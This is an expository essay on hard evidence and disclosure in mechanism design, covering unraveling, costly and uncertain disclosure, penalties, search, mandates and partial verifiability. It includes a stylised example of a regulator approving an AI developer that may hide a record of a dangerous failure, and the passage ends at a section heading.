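# Compelled and voluntary disclosure of verifiable evidence in mechanism design and audit

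## What separates voluntary from compelled disclosure?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies which rules lead to good decisions when the people who hold the relevant information have interests of their own. Part of it concerns verifiable evidence, such as receipts, test results and logs, which the holder can show or withhold but cannot fake. A court ruling on a debt or a regulator ruling on a product needs such evidence, and somebody else usually has it. Under voluntary disclosure, the holder decides whether to show it. Compelled disclosure is supposed to take that decision away, but much of what lawyers and regulators call compulsion falls short of this, and how far it falls short determines what the court or regulator can learn.

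In economics, the principal is the party who makes a decision, and the agent is the party who knows something relevant to it. The agent's type is what the agent privately knows or is. For example, a debtor who has paid is a different type from one who has not. A mechanism is the principal's rule for turning what the agent says and shows into a decision. Most of the theory also assumes commitment, meaning that the principal announces the mechanism before the agent acts and then sticks to it. A regulator violates this assumption if it promises leniency to firms that report their own faults and then uses the reports to prosecute them, and firms will soon stop reporting.

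### Talk and evidence

A message is cheap talk if every type can send it and it affects payoffs only through the decision. For example, "I have paid" is cheap talk because a debtor who has not paid can say it too. Kartik and Tercieux (2012) observe in *Implementation with Evidence* that nearly all classical work on mechanisms assumed that messages were cheap talk.

A document, however formal, can help a court establish what happened only if it is available in some circumstances and not in others. *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability* (Bull and Watson, 2004) gives the example of a debtor and a creditor in court. The debtor can produce a receipt or a cancelled cheque only if she paid, but she can bring a friend to testify that she paid whether or not she did. Similarly, the creditor can show a bank notice of a bounced cheque only if no payment arrived, but he can always find a colleague to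 say that none did. Bull and Watson class both testimonies as "cheap documents".

Write θ for the agent's type and E(θ) for the set of items that an agent of type θ can present. If the agent presents an item e, the principal can conclude that the true type is one of those that have e available, the set {θ : e ∈ E(θ)}. Let ∅ stand for presenting nothing. Then, leaving out the cheque,

E(paid) = {receipt, friend, ∅} and E(unpaid) = {friend, ∅}.

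A receipt proves that the agent paid. A friend's word is consistent with the agent having paid or not, and so is silence. Treating silence as another item of evidence loses no generality, as Kartik and Tercieux note, and a bundle of documents can also count as a single item. An agent who is free to hand over everything at once therefore always has one presentation that proves everything the agent's evidence could prove. Theorists call this property normality.

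The simplifying assumptions behind this notation are that showing an item in E(θ) is free and that producing one outside it is either impossible or too expensive for any decision to justify. Bull and Watson accept that real evidence often costs something to produce, and they regard their model as a good approximation when that cost is small.

Varying the set of messages a sender may send can model the whole range from cheap talk to compelled disclosure. In Escudé (2024), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, a sender who has privately learned that some state holds with probability s may send any message in a set M(s). If M(s) is the same large set for every s, talk is cheap. If a sender with one finding can send every message available to a sender with another, but not the reverse, claims are partly verifiable. If M(s) = {s}, the sender can only report what she found. This is pure compelled disclosure,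 because she cannot stay silent. Escudé takes no position on what determines the message set, but that is most of the problem for anyone who wants to impose M(s) = {s} on a real company.

### The coin

An example in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (Bull and Watson, 2002) clearly shows why silence is so hard to remove. A man goes on an archaeological expedition. In state Y he has found a particular rare coin; in state N he has not. He can present any of his possessions to an outside enforcer, such as a court. He can also hide or get rid of the coin, and the enforcer cannot search everywhere it might be. His available evidence is therefore E(Y) = {coin, ∅} and E(N) = {∅}.

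The coin is evidence because it can appear only in state Y. The finder chooses whether to present it, and Bull and Watson call such a choice an inalienable action. Formally, the designer of a mechanism picks a set of messages and a function that assigns a decision to every combination of message and evidence. The designer can attach any consequence to the coin's appearance or absence, but cannot present the coin for the finder. Kartik and Tercieux contrast this with a hypothetical planner who chooses both the evidence and the decision, which would make the evidence alienable.

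Under inalienability, the enforcer can reward finders but not tax them, because a finder will produce the coin to collect a payment but hide it to avoid a tax. Bull and Watson's 2004 paper shows this for a contract between two parties who both know the true state. Player 1 has a document d in state a and nothing in state b, and player 2 has no documents. The parties want player 1 to pay player 2 an amount t in state a and nothing in state b. The court sees only whether d appears, so the payment must depend on d. Player 1 will show d only if doing so does not cost her money, so the contract works only for t ≤ 0. If the contract instead makes player 1 pay when d is missing, she has to pay in state b, where d never existed.

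In Bull and Watson's terms, showing d is positive evidence of state a, and failing to show it is negative evidence of state b. Positive evidence rules out states whatever the agent's motives, but the strength of negative evidence depends on the agent's incentive to disclose. Bull and Watson cite *State v. Simons*, in which the defendant was accused of selling spirits without a licence. The prosecution offered no evidence that he lacked one, but the court found against him on that point because he failed to produce it. The inference is sound if a defendant with a licence would have produced it, as Simons surely would have, but it would be worthless if licence-holders had some reason to conceal their licences. Where the inference is strong enough, type after type can find it better to disclose, until only the worst type has anything to gain from silence. This process is known as unraveling.

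### What a power to compel can consist of

A statute with the words "must disclose" may let the principal penalize silence, order production, search for evidence, or demand that new evidence be created. These powers address different parts of the problem.

A penalty for silence does not change E(θ), so the agent can still present ∅ and accept the penalty. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, observes that compliance with mandatory disclosure is voluntary. In his model, a seller sometimes receives an estimate v of an asset's value before selling it, and must disclose any estimate he receives. A seller who received no estimate cannot prove that. After a sale without disclosure, a fact finder investigates and discovers any withheld estimate with probability q. If the fact finder discovers one, the seller pays damages of β times the buyer's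 overpayment, P(nd) − P(v), where P(nd) is the price after silence and P(v) is the price that disclosure would have brought.

Suppose that a seller who is caught keeps the sale price and pays the damages out of it. Withholding then beats disclosing when

(P(nd) − P(v)) × (1 − qβ) > 0.

As long as qβ is below 1, the second factor is positive, so the seller withholds whenever the asset would sell for more after silence than after disclosure. At given prices, he makes the same choice as he would without damages. Suppose the asset sells for 100 if he stays silent and 80 if he discloses. With a one-in-four chance of detection and double damages, withholding raises the price by 20 and costs him 10 in damages on average. Only a multiplier above four would reverse his choice, and no multiplier would do so if q were zero.

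A fine for withholding evidence works only where someone can find out that the evidence exists. Dahm, González and Porteiro therefore model enforcement as an agency that spends resources on detecting what a firm withheld and then fines it. Fining silence itself would require no detection, but it would punish sellers who never received an estimate along with those who hid one, and sellers without an estimate could do nothing to avoid the fine.

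Ordered production goes further, because the principal names an item and demands it. Litigants in the United States do this in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side may request the other's documents. Bull and Watson show that if courts could enforce every legitimate request, each party would in effect hold copies of the other's documents. Each would then submit the documents the other wanted to suppress, so the difference between positive and negative evidence would no longer matter. They think such a system is typically infeasible, because when a party produces nothing, the court cannot tell whether the party is refusing or the document does not exist without already knowing the fact in dispute.

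Bull and Watson allow one exception, when the court knows that a certain class of documents always exists. It can then insist on seeing at least one of them. For example, every honest company with a bank account has a statement for March, whatever it shows, so an order to produce it can remove ∅ from the company's options. An order to produce "any report of serious defects" cannot do that, because a well-run company may have no such report.

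In a search, the principal or an auditor looks for the evidence instead of waiting for the agent to disclose it. An enforcer who could look in every hiding place would not need the finder's cooperation, and Bull and Watson rule this out by assumption to isolate the finder's choice. Real searches find the coin only some of the time. When they fail, the enforcer's remaining doubt depends on how many places he missed. The q in Dye's formula also comes from search, by a fact finder who, when successful, reports both that the seller withheld something and what it was. A penalty and a search are therefore hard to assess separately, because the deterrent effect of each depends on the other.

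A duty to create evidence changes E(θ) itself. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) uses the example of liver transplantation in the United States, where a score calculated from laboratory results measures how ill each patient is and largely determines their priority. Transplant centres must recertify the score every seven days for the most critically ill group and every month, three months or year for the others. They may also update it voluntarily between those dates. Administrative records show that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and hold back changes that lower it until the end of the permitted window.

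In Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's model, a scheduled test is worth more to the principal than an optional one because the principal can punish silence. A test reveals the current state for certain, but an agent who does not test may still learn the state by chance. When the principal has not requested a test, a blank report could come from an agent who knows nothing or from one who is withholding an unwelcome result. When the principal has requested a test, the agent could always have complied, so a blank report is disobedience, and the principal can commit in advance to respond with the decision the agent likes least. This penalty is clumsy in Dye's setting but usable here because the duty to test removes the innocent explanation for silence. Testing burdens both sides, so Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez do not recommend testing all the time.

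All this depends on a test that gives a result whenever someone runs it. In the model of *Brave New Data* (2026), the agent instead puts effort into looking for conclusive proof and may not find any. She can withhold what she finds but cannot fabricate it, so her silence could again mean either that her search failed or that she hid what she found. Requiring a company to run a specified test and file the result is therefore a much stronger measure than requiring it to look for problems and report what it finds, although the two can sound alike in a statute.

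### A developer with something to show, or to hide

The same distinctions apply to companies that build AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, distinguishes transparency from audits. Transparency is what companies disclose to the public, voluntarily or under a mandate, and audits check those disclosures. Checking a company's claims has limited value when it has claimed little or nothing. The main issue is then what the company could have disclosed and why it did not.

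Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer may release a system. The developer is either safe or risky and knows which. It wants approval either way, while the regulator wants to approve only a safe developer and initially believes the developer is safe with probability p. The regulator commits to a rule, the developer presents whatever it likes from E(θ), and the regulator applies the rule.

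In version A, a safe developer holds a certificate that a risky one cannot obtain, perhaps from a demanding test that a risky system always fails:

E(safe) = {certificate, ∅} and E(risky) = {∅}.

In version B, a risky developer holds a damaging record, such as an internal log of a dangerous failure. A safe developer has no such log, and it has no document to prove that there is none:

E(safe) = {∅} and E(risky) = {record, ∅}.

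In both versions, one type of developer has a single item of evidence that reveals its type and the other has nothing, so a regulator with access to the developer's files would learn the type at once. Without that access, the regulator depends on what the developer chooses to present. In version A, the developer that wants to be recognised has the item and can present it. In version B, that developer has nothing to present, and a risky developer can imitate it perfectly by withholding the log.

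The question is whether a regulator who can only announce a rule and wait for the developer's choice can tell safe from risky in both versions. If no such rule works in one of the versions, the next question is which additional power the regulator would need (to fine, to order, to search or to require a test) and how much of it.

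## When does voluntary disclosure reveal everything?

Voluntary disclosure is enough in version A, where the regulator can approve any developer that shows the certificate, but not in version B, where the only revealing item is a log that its owner wants to hide.

The two-type case is simpler than most, because agents usually hold evidence that is neither the best nor the worst possible. Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) argued that voluntary disclosure still reveals every type, so a developer with a mediocre test result cannot pass for a better one by showing nothing. The decision-maker in their models, called the receiver, commits to nothing in advance. She looks at what the agent shows her, forms the best estimate she can and acts on it.

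### Unraveling

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates the argument with students' grades. Suppose that grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and that an employer values each student at the grade average she expects the student to have. At first, only students with at least 3.8 show their transcripts. The silent students then average 2.9. The employer would value a silent student with a 3.5 at only 2.9, so he shows his transcript, and so does everyone else above 2.9. The remaining silent students average 2.45, which gives everyone between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to disclose. The next two averages are about 2.23 and 2.11. Each round halves the gap between the silent students' average and 2.0, and after ten rounds the employer values a silent student at less than 2.002.

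The result does not depend on students going through these rounds. Let P be the value that the employer puts on a silent student. Everyone above P gains by disclosing, so the silent students all have P or less. If the employer is right about them on average, then

P = E[x | x ≤ P],

where x is a student's grade average and the right-hand side is the mean among students at or below P. But when grades are spread continuously, that mean is below P for every P above 2.0. The equation therefore has no solution above the bottom of the range. Everyone discloses, except perhaps a student with exactly 2.0, who gets the same treatment either way.

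The argument assumes that showing the transcript costs nothing, that the employer knows every student has one, that all students want to look as good as possible, and that the employer draws the right inference from silence. In *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology*, Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter add to a similar list the condition that both sides interpret the evidence in the same way.

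The argument for full disclosure also assumes that the receiver can respond to small differences. An employer who sets salaries can pay someone with a 3.5 slightly more than someone with a 3.4, but a regulator who can only approve or refuse cannot adjust this finely. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a seller whose product quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In one version, the seller profits only if the buyer takes the product with an add-on, which she does if she expects the quality to be at least 3/4. The seller can prove any true statement about the quality, however vague.

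In one equilibrium, every seller above 1/2 proves only that his quality is at least 1/2. Their average quality is 3/4, so the buyer takes the bundle from all of them. A seller with quality 0.9 could prove more, but he already makes the sale, so he has no reason to separate himself from a seller with quality 0.6. Half of these sellers would have failed to sell if the buyer had known their quality.

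Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game, and the best one for the buyer. It arises if she assumes that every vague statement comes from the worst seller who could truthfully make it, since sellers above 3/4 must then be precise. The theory does not determine which of the two equilibria will occur, and the difference can matter a lot. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that when the receiver has only two options and there are many possible qualities, the seller's best equilibrium gives him as much as he could get by committing to a disclosure policy before learning his quality. A mandate to disclose can therefore help a receiver with a yes-or-no decision even when evidence is free and everybody has it.

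### When disclosure is costly

Verrecchia (1983) dropped the premise that disclosure is free. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or it might be the damage done when a competitor reads the same document. Let the agent be a seller who knows the value x of an asset and must pay c to disclose it. Buyers pay what they expect the asset to be worth. The seller now discloses only if x − c is at least the price he would get by staying silent, so disclosure stops at a threshold T where

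T − c = E[x | x ≤ T].

Smith simplifies the original model by assuming that buyers are indifferent to risk. In this version, the seller at the threshold is just willing to pay c to separate himself from the sellers who stay silent.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean value below the disclosure threshold T is T/2, so T is twice the disclosure cost c. With a cost of 0.1, sellers with values below 0.2 stay silent, and buyers pay 0.1 for a silent seller's asset. The other 80 percent of sellers disclose. If the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses. The threshold falls to zero as the cost does, so the unraveling result nearly holds when the cost is small.

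Smith points out that sellers as a group gain nothing by spending money on disclosure. Buyers pay the right price on average whether or not anyone discloses, so the average price is 0.5 either way. With a disclosure cost of 0.1, the average seller spends 0.08. All sellers would be better off agreeing in advance never to disclose, but once a seller knows that his asset is worth 0.9, he would rather pay the 0.1 to disclose it.

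This model is often criticised for assuming that disclosure costs every type the same, although when news helps a competitor, better news often helps it more. Competition also casts doubt on the premise that all types want the same thing. A firm usually wants investors to think highly of its prospects, but it may want potential competitors to think poorly of them. If the firm has found a cheaper way to manufacture, both motives favour disclosure, because the news raises the share price and discourages rivals. If it has found strong demand for a product that anyone could make, the news raises the share price but attracts competition.

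Smith describes a model by Darrough and Stoughton (1990) in which a firm faces a single competitor deciding whether to enter its market. The firm discloses everything if the market already looks promising or entry is cheap, since the competitor will probably enter anyway and the firm may as well please its investors. If prospects look poor or entry is expensive, the competitor's decision may depend on what the firm discloses, so the firm withholds some or all of its news. Wagenhofer (1990) found equilibria in which firms disclose only middling news, so silence can come from a firm with excellent prospects and does not prove bad news.

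### When the agent may have nothing to show

Releasing a manager's annual earnings forecast would often move the share price without changing what the firm earns, so competitive damage cannot explain why the manager keeps it private. Dye (1985) set out to explain this reluctance in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In his model, as in his later one on penalties, investors are unsure whether the manager has information, because a manager who has none cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

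Let h be the probability that the agent holds evidence of x, and let μ be the mean of x. Disclosure is free. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter, whose own model concerns evidence about a firm's risk, explain why agents with evidence will neither all disclose it nor all withhold it. If investors believed that everyone with evidence disclosed it, they would assume that a silent agent was uninformed and estimate x at μ, so agents with bad news would stay silent. If investors believed that nobody disclosed, agents with good news would disclose it.

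The outcome is a threshold T. An agent whose evidence shows exactly T must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so T must equal the receiver's estimate after silence. Write F(T) for the probability that x is below T. Then

T = [(1 − h)μ + hF(T) × E(x | x < T)] / [(1 − h) + hF(T)].

The first term in the numerator comes from agents who have no evidence, and the second from agents who are hiding bad evidence.

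Now let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the agent hold evidence with probability 1/2. Agents without evidence are half of the total and average 1/2. Agents with evidence below T are T/2 of the total and average T/2. The condition becomes

T = (1/4 + T²/4) / (1/2 + T/2),

which simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0. The positive solution is T = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. An agent who can prove a value above 0.414 does so, and an agent with evidence of anything lower stays silent.

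The rounds of disclosure that emptied the silent group in the grades example now stop almost at once. Suppose the receiver begins by valuing silent agents at 0.5. Everyone with evidence below 0.5 withholds it, which lowers the average value of silent agents to 0.417. Agents with evidence between 0.417 and 0.5 then disclose, and the average settles at 0.414. It falls no further because agents without evidence have nothing to disclose, however low the receiver's valuation of them.

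In this example, about 71 percent of agents stay silent, and roughly seven in ten of those have no evidence. The receiver values every silent agent at 0.414. Agents without evidence are worth 0.5 on average, but they are undervalued because the receiver cannot distinguish them from agents who are hiding evidence, who are worth only 0.207 on average.

To see what this costs the receiver, take the square of the gap between her estimate and the true value, averaged over all cases. If nobody discloses, she always guesses 0.5 and her expected squared error is 1/12. If she could search and always find whatever evidence existed, she would make no error in half the cases and would guess 0.5 in the other half. Voluntary disclosure falls between the two:

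| What the receiver has | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.0833 |
| Voluntary disclosure | 0.0572 |
| Full search | 0.0417 |

Voluntary disclosure achieves about 63 percent of the improvement that a perfect search would bring. A search could remove the remaining 0.0155, most of which comes from overvaluing agents who hide bad evidence. The last 0.0417 comes from cases where there is no evidence to find, so only a duty to create evidence could reduce it.

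Even a small doubt about whether evidence exists can let agents withhold a surprising amount of bad news. For evenly spread values, the threshold is s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − h and h is the share of agents who hold evidence. If 90 percent of agents hold evidence, the bottom 24 percent of them withhold it. If 99 percent do, the bottom 9 percent withhold it.

The receiver cannot fix this by being more suspicious. Smith cites a result of Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) that the equilibrium estimate after silence is the lowest average that any policy of withholding could produce. In the example, no pattern of concealment would make silent agents worth less than 0.414 on average, so a receiver who valued them at 0.3 would be wrong. Whether she could gain by committing to that valuation beforehand is a separate question. For values between 0 and 1, the correct adverse inference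 from silence is an average value of 0 if disclosure is free and everybody has evidence, 0.1 if disclosure costs 0.1, and 0.414 if half of agents have no evidence.

Bad news from another source can lead an agent to disclose evidence he had withheld. Jung and Kwon observed that managers sometimes disclose information after investors independently learn of bad news, to show that things are not as bad as feared, and that this reveals the earlier withholding. Suppose a seller has evidence that the value is 0.3 but stays silent because buyers estimate it at 0.414 when he does. If buyers then learn from another source that the value is at most 0.6, their estimate after silence falls to about 0.249, so the seller now gains by showing his evidence.

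Whether Dye's model or Verrecchia's fits better depends on whether outsiders know that the agent has information. When a firm blacks out parts of a contract it must file with the securities regulator, readers know that the missing text exists, so disclosure costs are the more likely reason for withholding it. Drug development fits Dye's model better, because outsiders often do not know when a firm has results. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, cite an analysis of 400 randomly selected clinical trials, 30 percent of which had no disclosed results four years after they finished.

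Neither model accounts well for earnings forecasts. Smith questions whether a firm could have no worthwhile information about its own earnings. He also notes that managers often volunteer bad news, and cites Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020), who estimate that voluntary disclosure models cannot explain how often this happens. Both models assume that a manager cares only about the current share price. A manager who also wants a reputation for candour, or who fears a lawsuit for withholding bad news, has reasons to disclose that the models leave out.

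### Receivers who misread silence

All of these calculations assume that the receiver understands why agents stay silent. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption with a simple laboratory game in which a sender disclosed or withheld private information and a receiver then chose an action. They also asked participants for their beliefs, which let them distinguish senders who did not understand the game from those who expected to profit from silence.

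Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not unravel completely. How much they withheld closely tracked what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. The failure was largely on the receivers' side. Their actions and stated beliefs suggested that many were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback. This fits the grades example, where the better members of the silent group have no reason to leave it until the receiver realises that the group is worse than average. Someone who buys a house or approves a new kind of product may get very little of that feedback.

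Even if only some buyers make such mistakes, sellers with low-value assets can gain by staying silent. Suppose that every seller holds evidence and can disclose it for free, with values again spread evenly between 0 and 1. A share λ of buyers are naive and value a silent seller's asset at 0.5, while the rest correctly infer the average value of the assets that silent sellers hold. A seller who does not know which kind of buyer he will meet discloses only if his asset is worth more than T = λ/(1 + λ). If a quarter of buyers are naive, sellers with assets worth less than 0.2 stay silent. If half are naive, the threshold rises to 1/3, and naive buyers pay silent sellers 0.5 for assets worth about 0.17 on average.

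Some of these sellers would have disclosed if all buyers were careful, so careful buyers also lose information because of naive buyers' mistakes. Teaching buyers what silence means would restore unraveling here, but it would not help in Dye's model, where buyers already understand silence perfectly.

Receivers still need to be skeptical when disclosure is mandatory, because they may not learn what the sender knows even when nobody lies or stays silent. In an experiment reported in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), senders had to report their information truthfully but could choose how complex to make the report. They chose complex reports more than half the time. Receivers made systematic mistakes in assessing these reports, possibly because they did not realise that senders were using complexity strategically, and senders profited from the mistakes.

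### Which news a mandate should cover

If agents volunteer good news anyway, a law might only need to cover bad news. Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue (2021) reach this conclusion in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, mainly by arguing that such a law reduces wasteful spending on disclosure. In their starting model, sellers pay to disclose so that buyers can distinguish them from a silent group that includes sellers with the worst news. Forcing the sellers with the worst news to disclose improves the silent group, so buyers pay more for a silent seller's asset. Some sellers with moderately good news then no longer find disclosure worth its cost.

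Xue (2019), in *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement*, gives an earlier version of the model. The law can require sellers to disclose some values but cannot forbid them from disclosing others, since they could always find another channel. Disclosure costs c whether or not the law requires it. The efficient law maximizes the price sellers expect, net of disclosure costs, before they learn their values. The average price before these costs is the same under every law, so the efficient law makes disclosure as rare as possible.

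The solution has two thresholds. Sellers below θ must disclose, sellers above τ choose to, and those in between stay silent. The silent group now excludes the worst news, so the condition for voluntary disclosure becomes

τ − c = E[x | θ ≤ x ≤ τ].

The efficient θ also satisfies

F(τ) − F(θ) = f(τ)(τ − θ),

where f is the density of values. For a distribution with a single peak, θ lies below the peak and τ above it. News near the peak stays hidden because it changes buyers' beliefs the least, so it is the least worth paying to reveal.

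In an example where values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and disclosure costs 1, sellers with values above about 0.48 disclose without a law, which is 31.5 percent of them. Solving Xue's two conditions gives a mandate for values below −1.59, which covers 5.5 percent of sellers. The voluntary threshold then rises to 0.73, so 23.4 percent disclose by choice and the total share disclosing falls to about 29 percent. Buyers still learn more, with their expected squared error falling from about 0.33 to 0.26, because the mandate reveals extreme values while the values no longer disclosed, between 0.48 and 0.73, are moderate. Xue's definition of efficiency excludes this gain, since buyers in the model pay a fair price whether or not they have the extra information. A regulator who needs the information to make a decision would count the gain, and might want a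 wider mandate than the efficient one.

The efficient mandate shrinks as disclosure becomes more expensive and grows as sellers' information becomes more precise. Xue compares it with accounting rules that require firms to write down assets that have lost value but not to write up assets that have gained. Whether a mandate helps depends on how values are distributed. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and disclosure costs c, the silent group always covers a range of width 2c. Each percentage point of sellers forced to disclose at the bottom lets another percentage point stay silent at the top, so the total cost stays the same and the mandate achieves nothing by Xue's standard.

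Mandatory disclosure can change how much firms disclose voluntarily. In the usual models, it leaves investors with less uncertainty, so they judge silence less harshly and firms volunteer less. Banerjee and colleagues show that the added public information can instead lead firms to volunteer more when investors also trade on information of their own and either disclosure is expensive or investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything.

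Xue assumes that the law is perfectly enforceable. Private information becomes public after the sale, so an authority can check for free whether a silent seller should have reported something. In a variant where checking costs money, a mandate for bad news is still efficient as long as slightly widening a very narrow mandate adds almost nothing to the cost of checking. Xue leaves aside sellers who can claim to have had no information, because a mandate's effect on them depends on how someone later verifies that claim. This is the main difficulty in the example with the 0.414 threshold, because the agents who hide evidence there are exactly those that a mandate for bad news would target, and any of them can claim to have none.

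## How is an agent's limited ability to prove things modelled?

A principal who commits to a rule has more options than a receiver who only draws the best inference from silence. She can demand documents in stages, ask for some of them at random, or let the agent choose between procedures. A theorist who wants to show that no rule can separate the safe developer from the risky one in version B therefore has to rule out every possible procedure.

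When messages are cheap talk, the revelation principle makes this manageable. Suppose a complicated mechanism, perhaps with several rounds of offers, leads each type of agent to behave in a particular way. The principal can replace it with a simpler one, in which she asks the agent for his type and then makes the moves that type would have made. An agent who lies gets the result of another type's moves. He could have made those moves in the original mechanism and chose not to, so he has no reason to lie.

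The principal can therefore achieve whatever any mechanism achieves by asking for the type and making honesty worthwhile. Let f(θ) be the decision she wants for type θ, and u(x, θ) the value of decision x to that type. Instead of searching through all mechanisms, the theorist only has to check that

u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) for every pair of types θ and θ′.

This argument requires that every type can make every other type's moves, which fails when agents have evidence. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) gives an example with two types who both prefer decision x₁ to x₂. Type θ₁ can present e₁ or e₂, but type θ₂ can present only e₂. If the principal chooses x₁ on seeing e₁ and x₂ on seeing e₂, the two types get different decisions. If she instead asks the agent's type and relies only on the answer, both types say θ₁.

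### Claims that some types cannot make

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, gave each type θ a set M(θ) of types it can claim to be, which always includes θ itself. The principal attaches a decision to each claim, and the agent makes the claim in M(θ) that leads to the decision he likes best. The model has no documents, and M(θ) leaves out the claims that type θ could not make successfully.

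Green and Laffont (1986) found that truthful reporting is still enough if M, the mapping from each type to the claims it can make, satisfies the nested range condition, which requires that whenever θ₁ can claim to be θ₂, it can also make every claim that θ₂ can make. So if θ₁ can claim to be θ₂ and θ₂ can claim to be θ₃, then θ₁ can claim to be θ₃.

Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their example of what happens otherwise. There are three types, with M(θ₁) = {θ₁, θ₂}, M(θ₂) = {θ₂, θ₃} and M(θ₃) = {θ₃}. These could be weak, adequate and strong applicants for a grant, who can overstate their quality by one grade but not two. Every applicant gains 5 from the grant. The funder wants to give it only to adequate and strong applicants.

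| Applicant | Possible claims | If "adequate" and "strong" both earn the grant | If only "strong" earns the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (θ₁) | weak, adequate | claims "adequate", gets it | gets nothing |
| Adequate (θ₂) | adequate, strong | gets it | claims "strong", gets it |
| Strong (θ₃) | strong | gets it | gets it |

A funder who wants honest reports has to reward the claim "adequate", but weak applicants will then make it too. If she rewards only the claim "strong", adequate applicants will overstate their quality, and she will fund them and the strong applicants but not the weak ones, as she wanted. The same approach works with more grades. If applicants have grades from 1 to 10 and can overstate them by one, a funder who wants to support grades of 7 and above should demand a claim of at least 8. The approach fails only when she wants to support just the 10s, because she cannot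 demand a claim of 11.

To see why the nested range condition rules this out, suppose that a rule gives every type the intended decision although some types misreport. Let r(θ) be the claim that type θ makes. The principal switches to a rule under which claiming θ brings the decision that r(θ) used to bring. Type θ₁ then cannot gain by claiming θ₂. If it can claim θ₂, then by the nested range condition it can also claim r(θ₂), so it could have had the same decision under the old rule and did not prefer it. In the grant example, this step fails because a weak applicant can claim to be adequate but cannot make the claim that adequate applicants make.

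Researchers disagree about how often real situations meet the condition. In *Implementation with partial verification*, Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that it may be too restrictive for economic settings, so they study rules that need not produce truthful reports. They show that even partial verification may allow efficient trade between a buyer and a seller where it would otherwise be impossible. Strausz thinks the condition arises naturally in many practical cases, though he accepts that Singh and Wittman have natural examples where it fails. As the grant example suggests, an agent who can exaggerate by a limited amount violates the condition, because two small exaggerations add up to one that he could not get away with.

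In mechanisms with payments, the test for when truthful reporting is enough is slightly different, and the right condition is called strong decomposability. Auletta, Penna and colleagues had originally used a version of the nested range condition, which is slightly stronger. Lan Yu found the mistake and proved the right condition, and *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"* (Auletta, Penna and colleagues, 2011) corrected the theorem.

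### From claims to documents

Green and Laffont take M(θ) as given, but a regulator needs to know where it comes from. Bull and Watson derive it from the documents that each type holds. They rely on normality, which means that each type θ has an item e(θ), its full evidence, and any other type that can present e(θ) can also present everything else that θ can.

Lipman and Seppi (1995) had already stated the same condition in terms of facts instead of documents. Under their full reports condition, if a type can prove several facts one at a time, it can also prove all of them in a single presentation. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, give an example in which a time limit breaks this condition. Suppose that some people can play classical music on the piano, some can play blues, and some can play both or neither. A person who can play both could prove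 it with two pieces. If there is only time for one, she can prove either skill but not both, so no single presentation proves everything she could prove and normality fails.

Under normality, Bull and Watson let type θ claim to be θ′ exactly when θ holds the full evidence of θ′. This implies Green and Laffont's nested range condition, under which θ₁ can claim to be θ₃ if θ₁ can claim to be θ₂ and θ₂ can claim to be θ₃. The condition holds because θ₁ has all of θ₂'s evidence, which includes the full evidence of θ₃. Bull and Watson argue that agents often have normal evidence in practice, which supports the condition.

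The grant example violates normality as well as the nested range condition. If we treat each claim as a document, an adequate applicant holds the documents "adequate" and "strong". No other type holds both, so presenting the two together would identify him as adequate. But he can present only one, and each also belongs to another type.

With normal evidence, the principal can ask the agent for his type and his full evidence, and then decide. Asking for full evidence prevents as many types as possible from imitating each other. Ben-Porath and colleagues reduce the question of what she can achieve to two conditions. The main one is that

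u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) whenever θ can present the full evidence of θ′.

This is the inequality from the revelation principle, restricted to pairs of types in which one can imitate the other. It constrains withholding, because a type passes for one with less evidence by hiding some of its own. The other condition is that the principal can deter any presentation that is not some type's full evidence. For each such presentation, she needs a response that no type capable of making that presentation prefers to the decision intended for that type.

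In version B, when approval is the only thing at stake, the withholding constraint means that no rule can approve safe developers more often than risky ones. A risky developer can pass for a safe one by staying silent, so any rule must approve it at least as often.

Evidence that exists only by chance fits into the same framework if its existence is part of the type. In Dye's model, two sellers whose assets are both worth 0.3 count as different types if only one of them has proof, and the evidence is normal. Bull and Watson describe a party to a contract who either failed to invest (L), invested and has a document to prove it (H₁), or invested and has no proof (H₀). Types L and H₀ have the same evidence, so a contract that relies on evidence alone can encourage investment only by paying H₁ more. If investing costs 10 and leaves proof half the time, the contract has to pay at least 20 more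 for proof than for silence.

*Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (2026), by Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, extends the theory to agents who first have to search for evidence. It also covers agents who choose an action that generates a random signal, and this signal may be correlated with the agent's type.

### When the agent can show only part of the evidence

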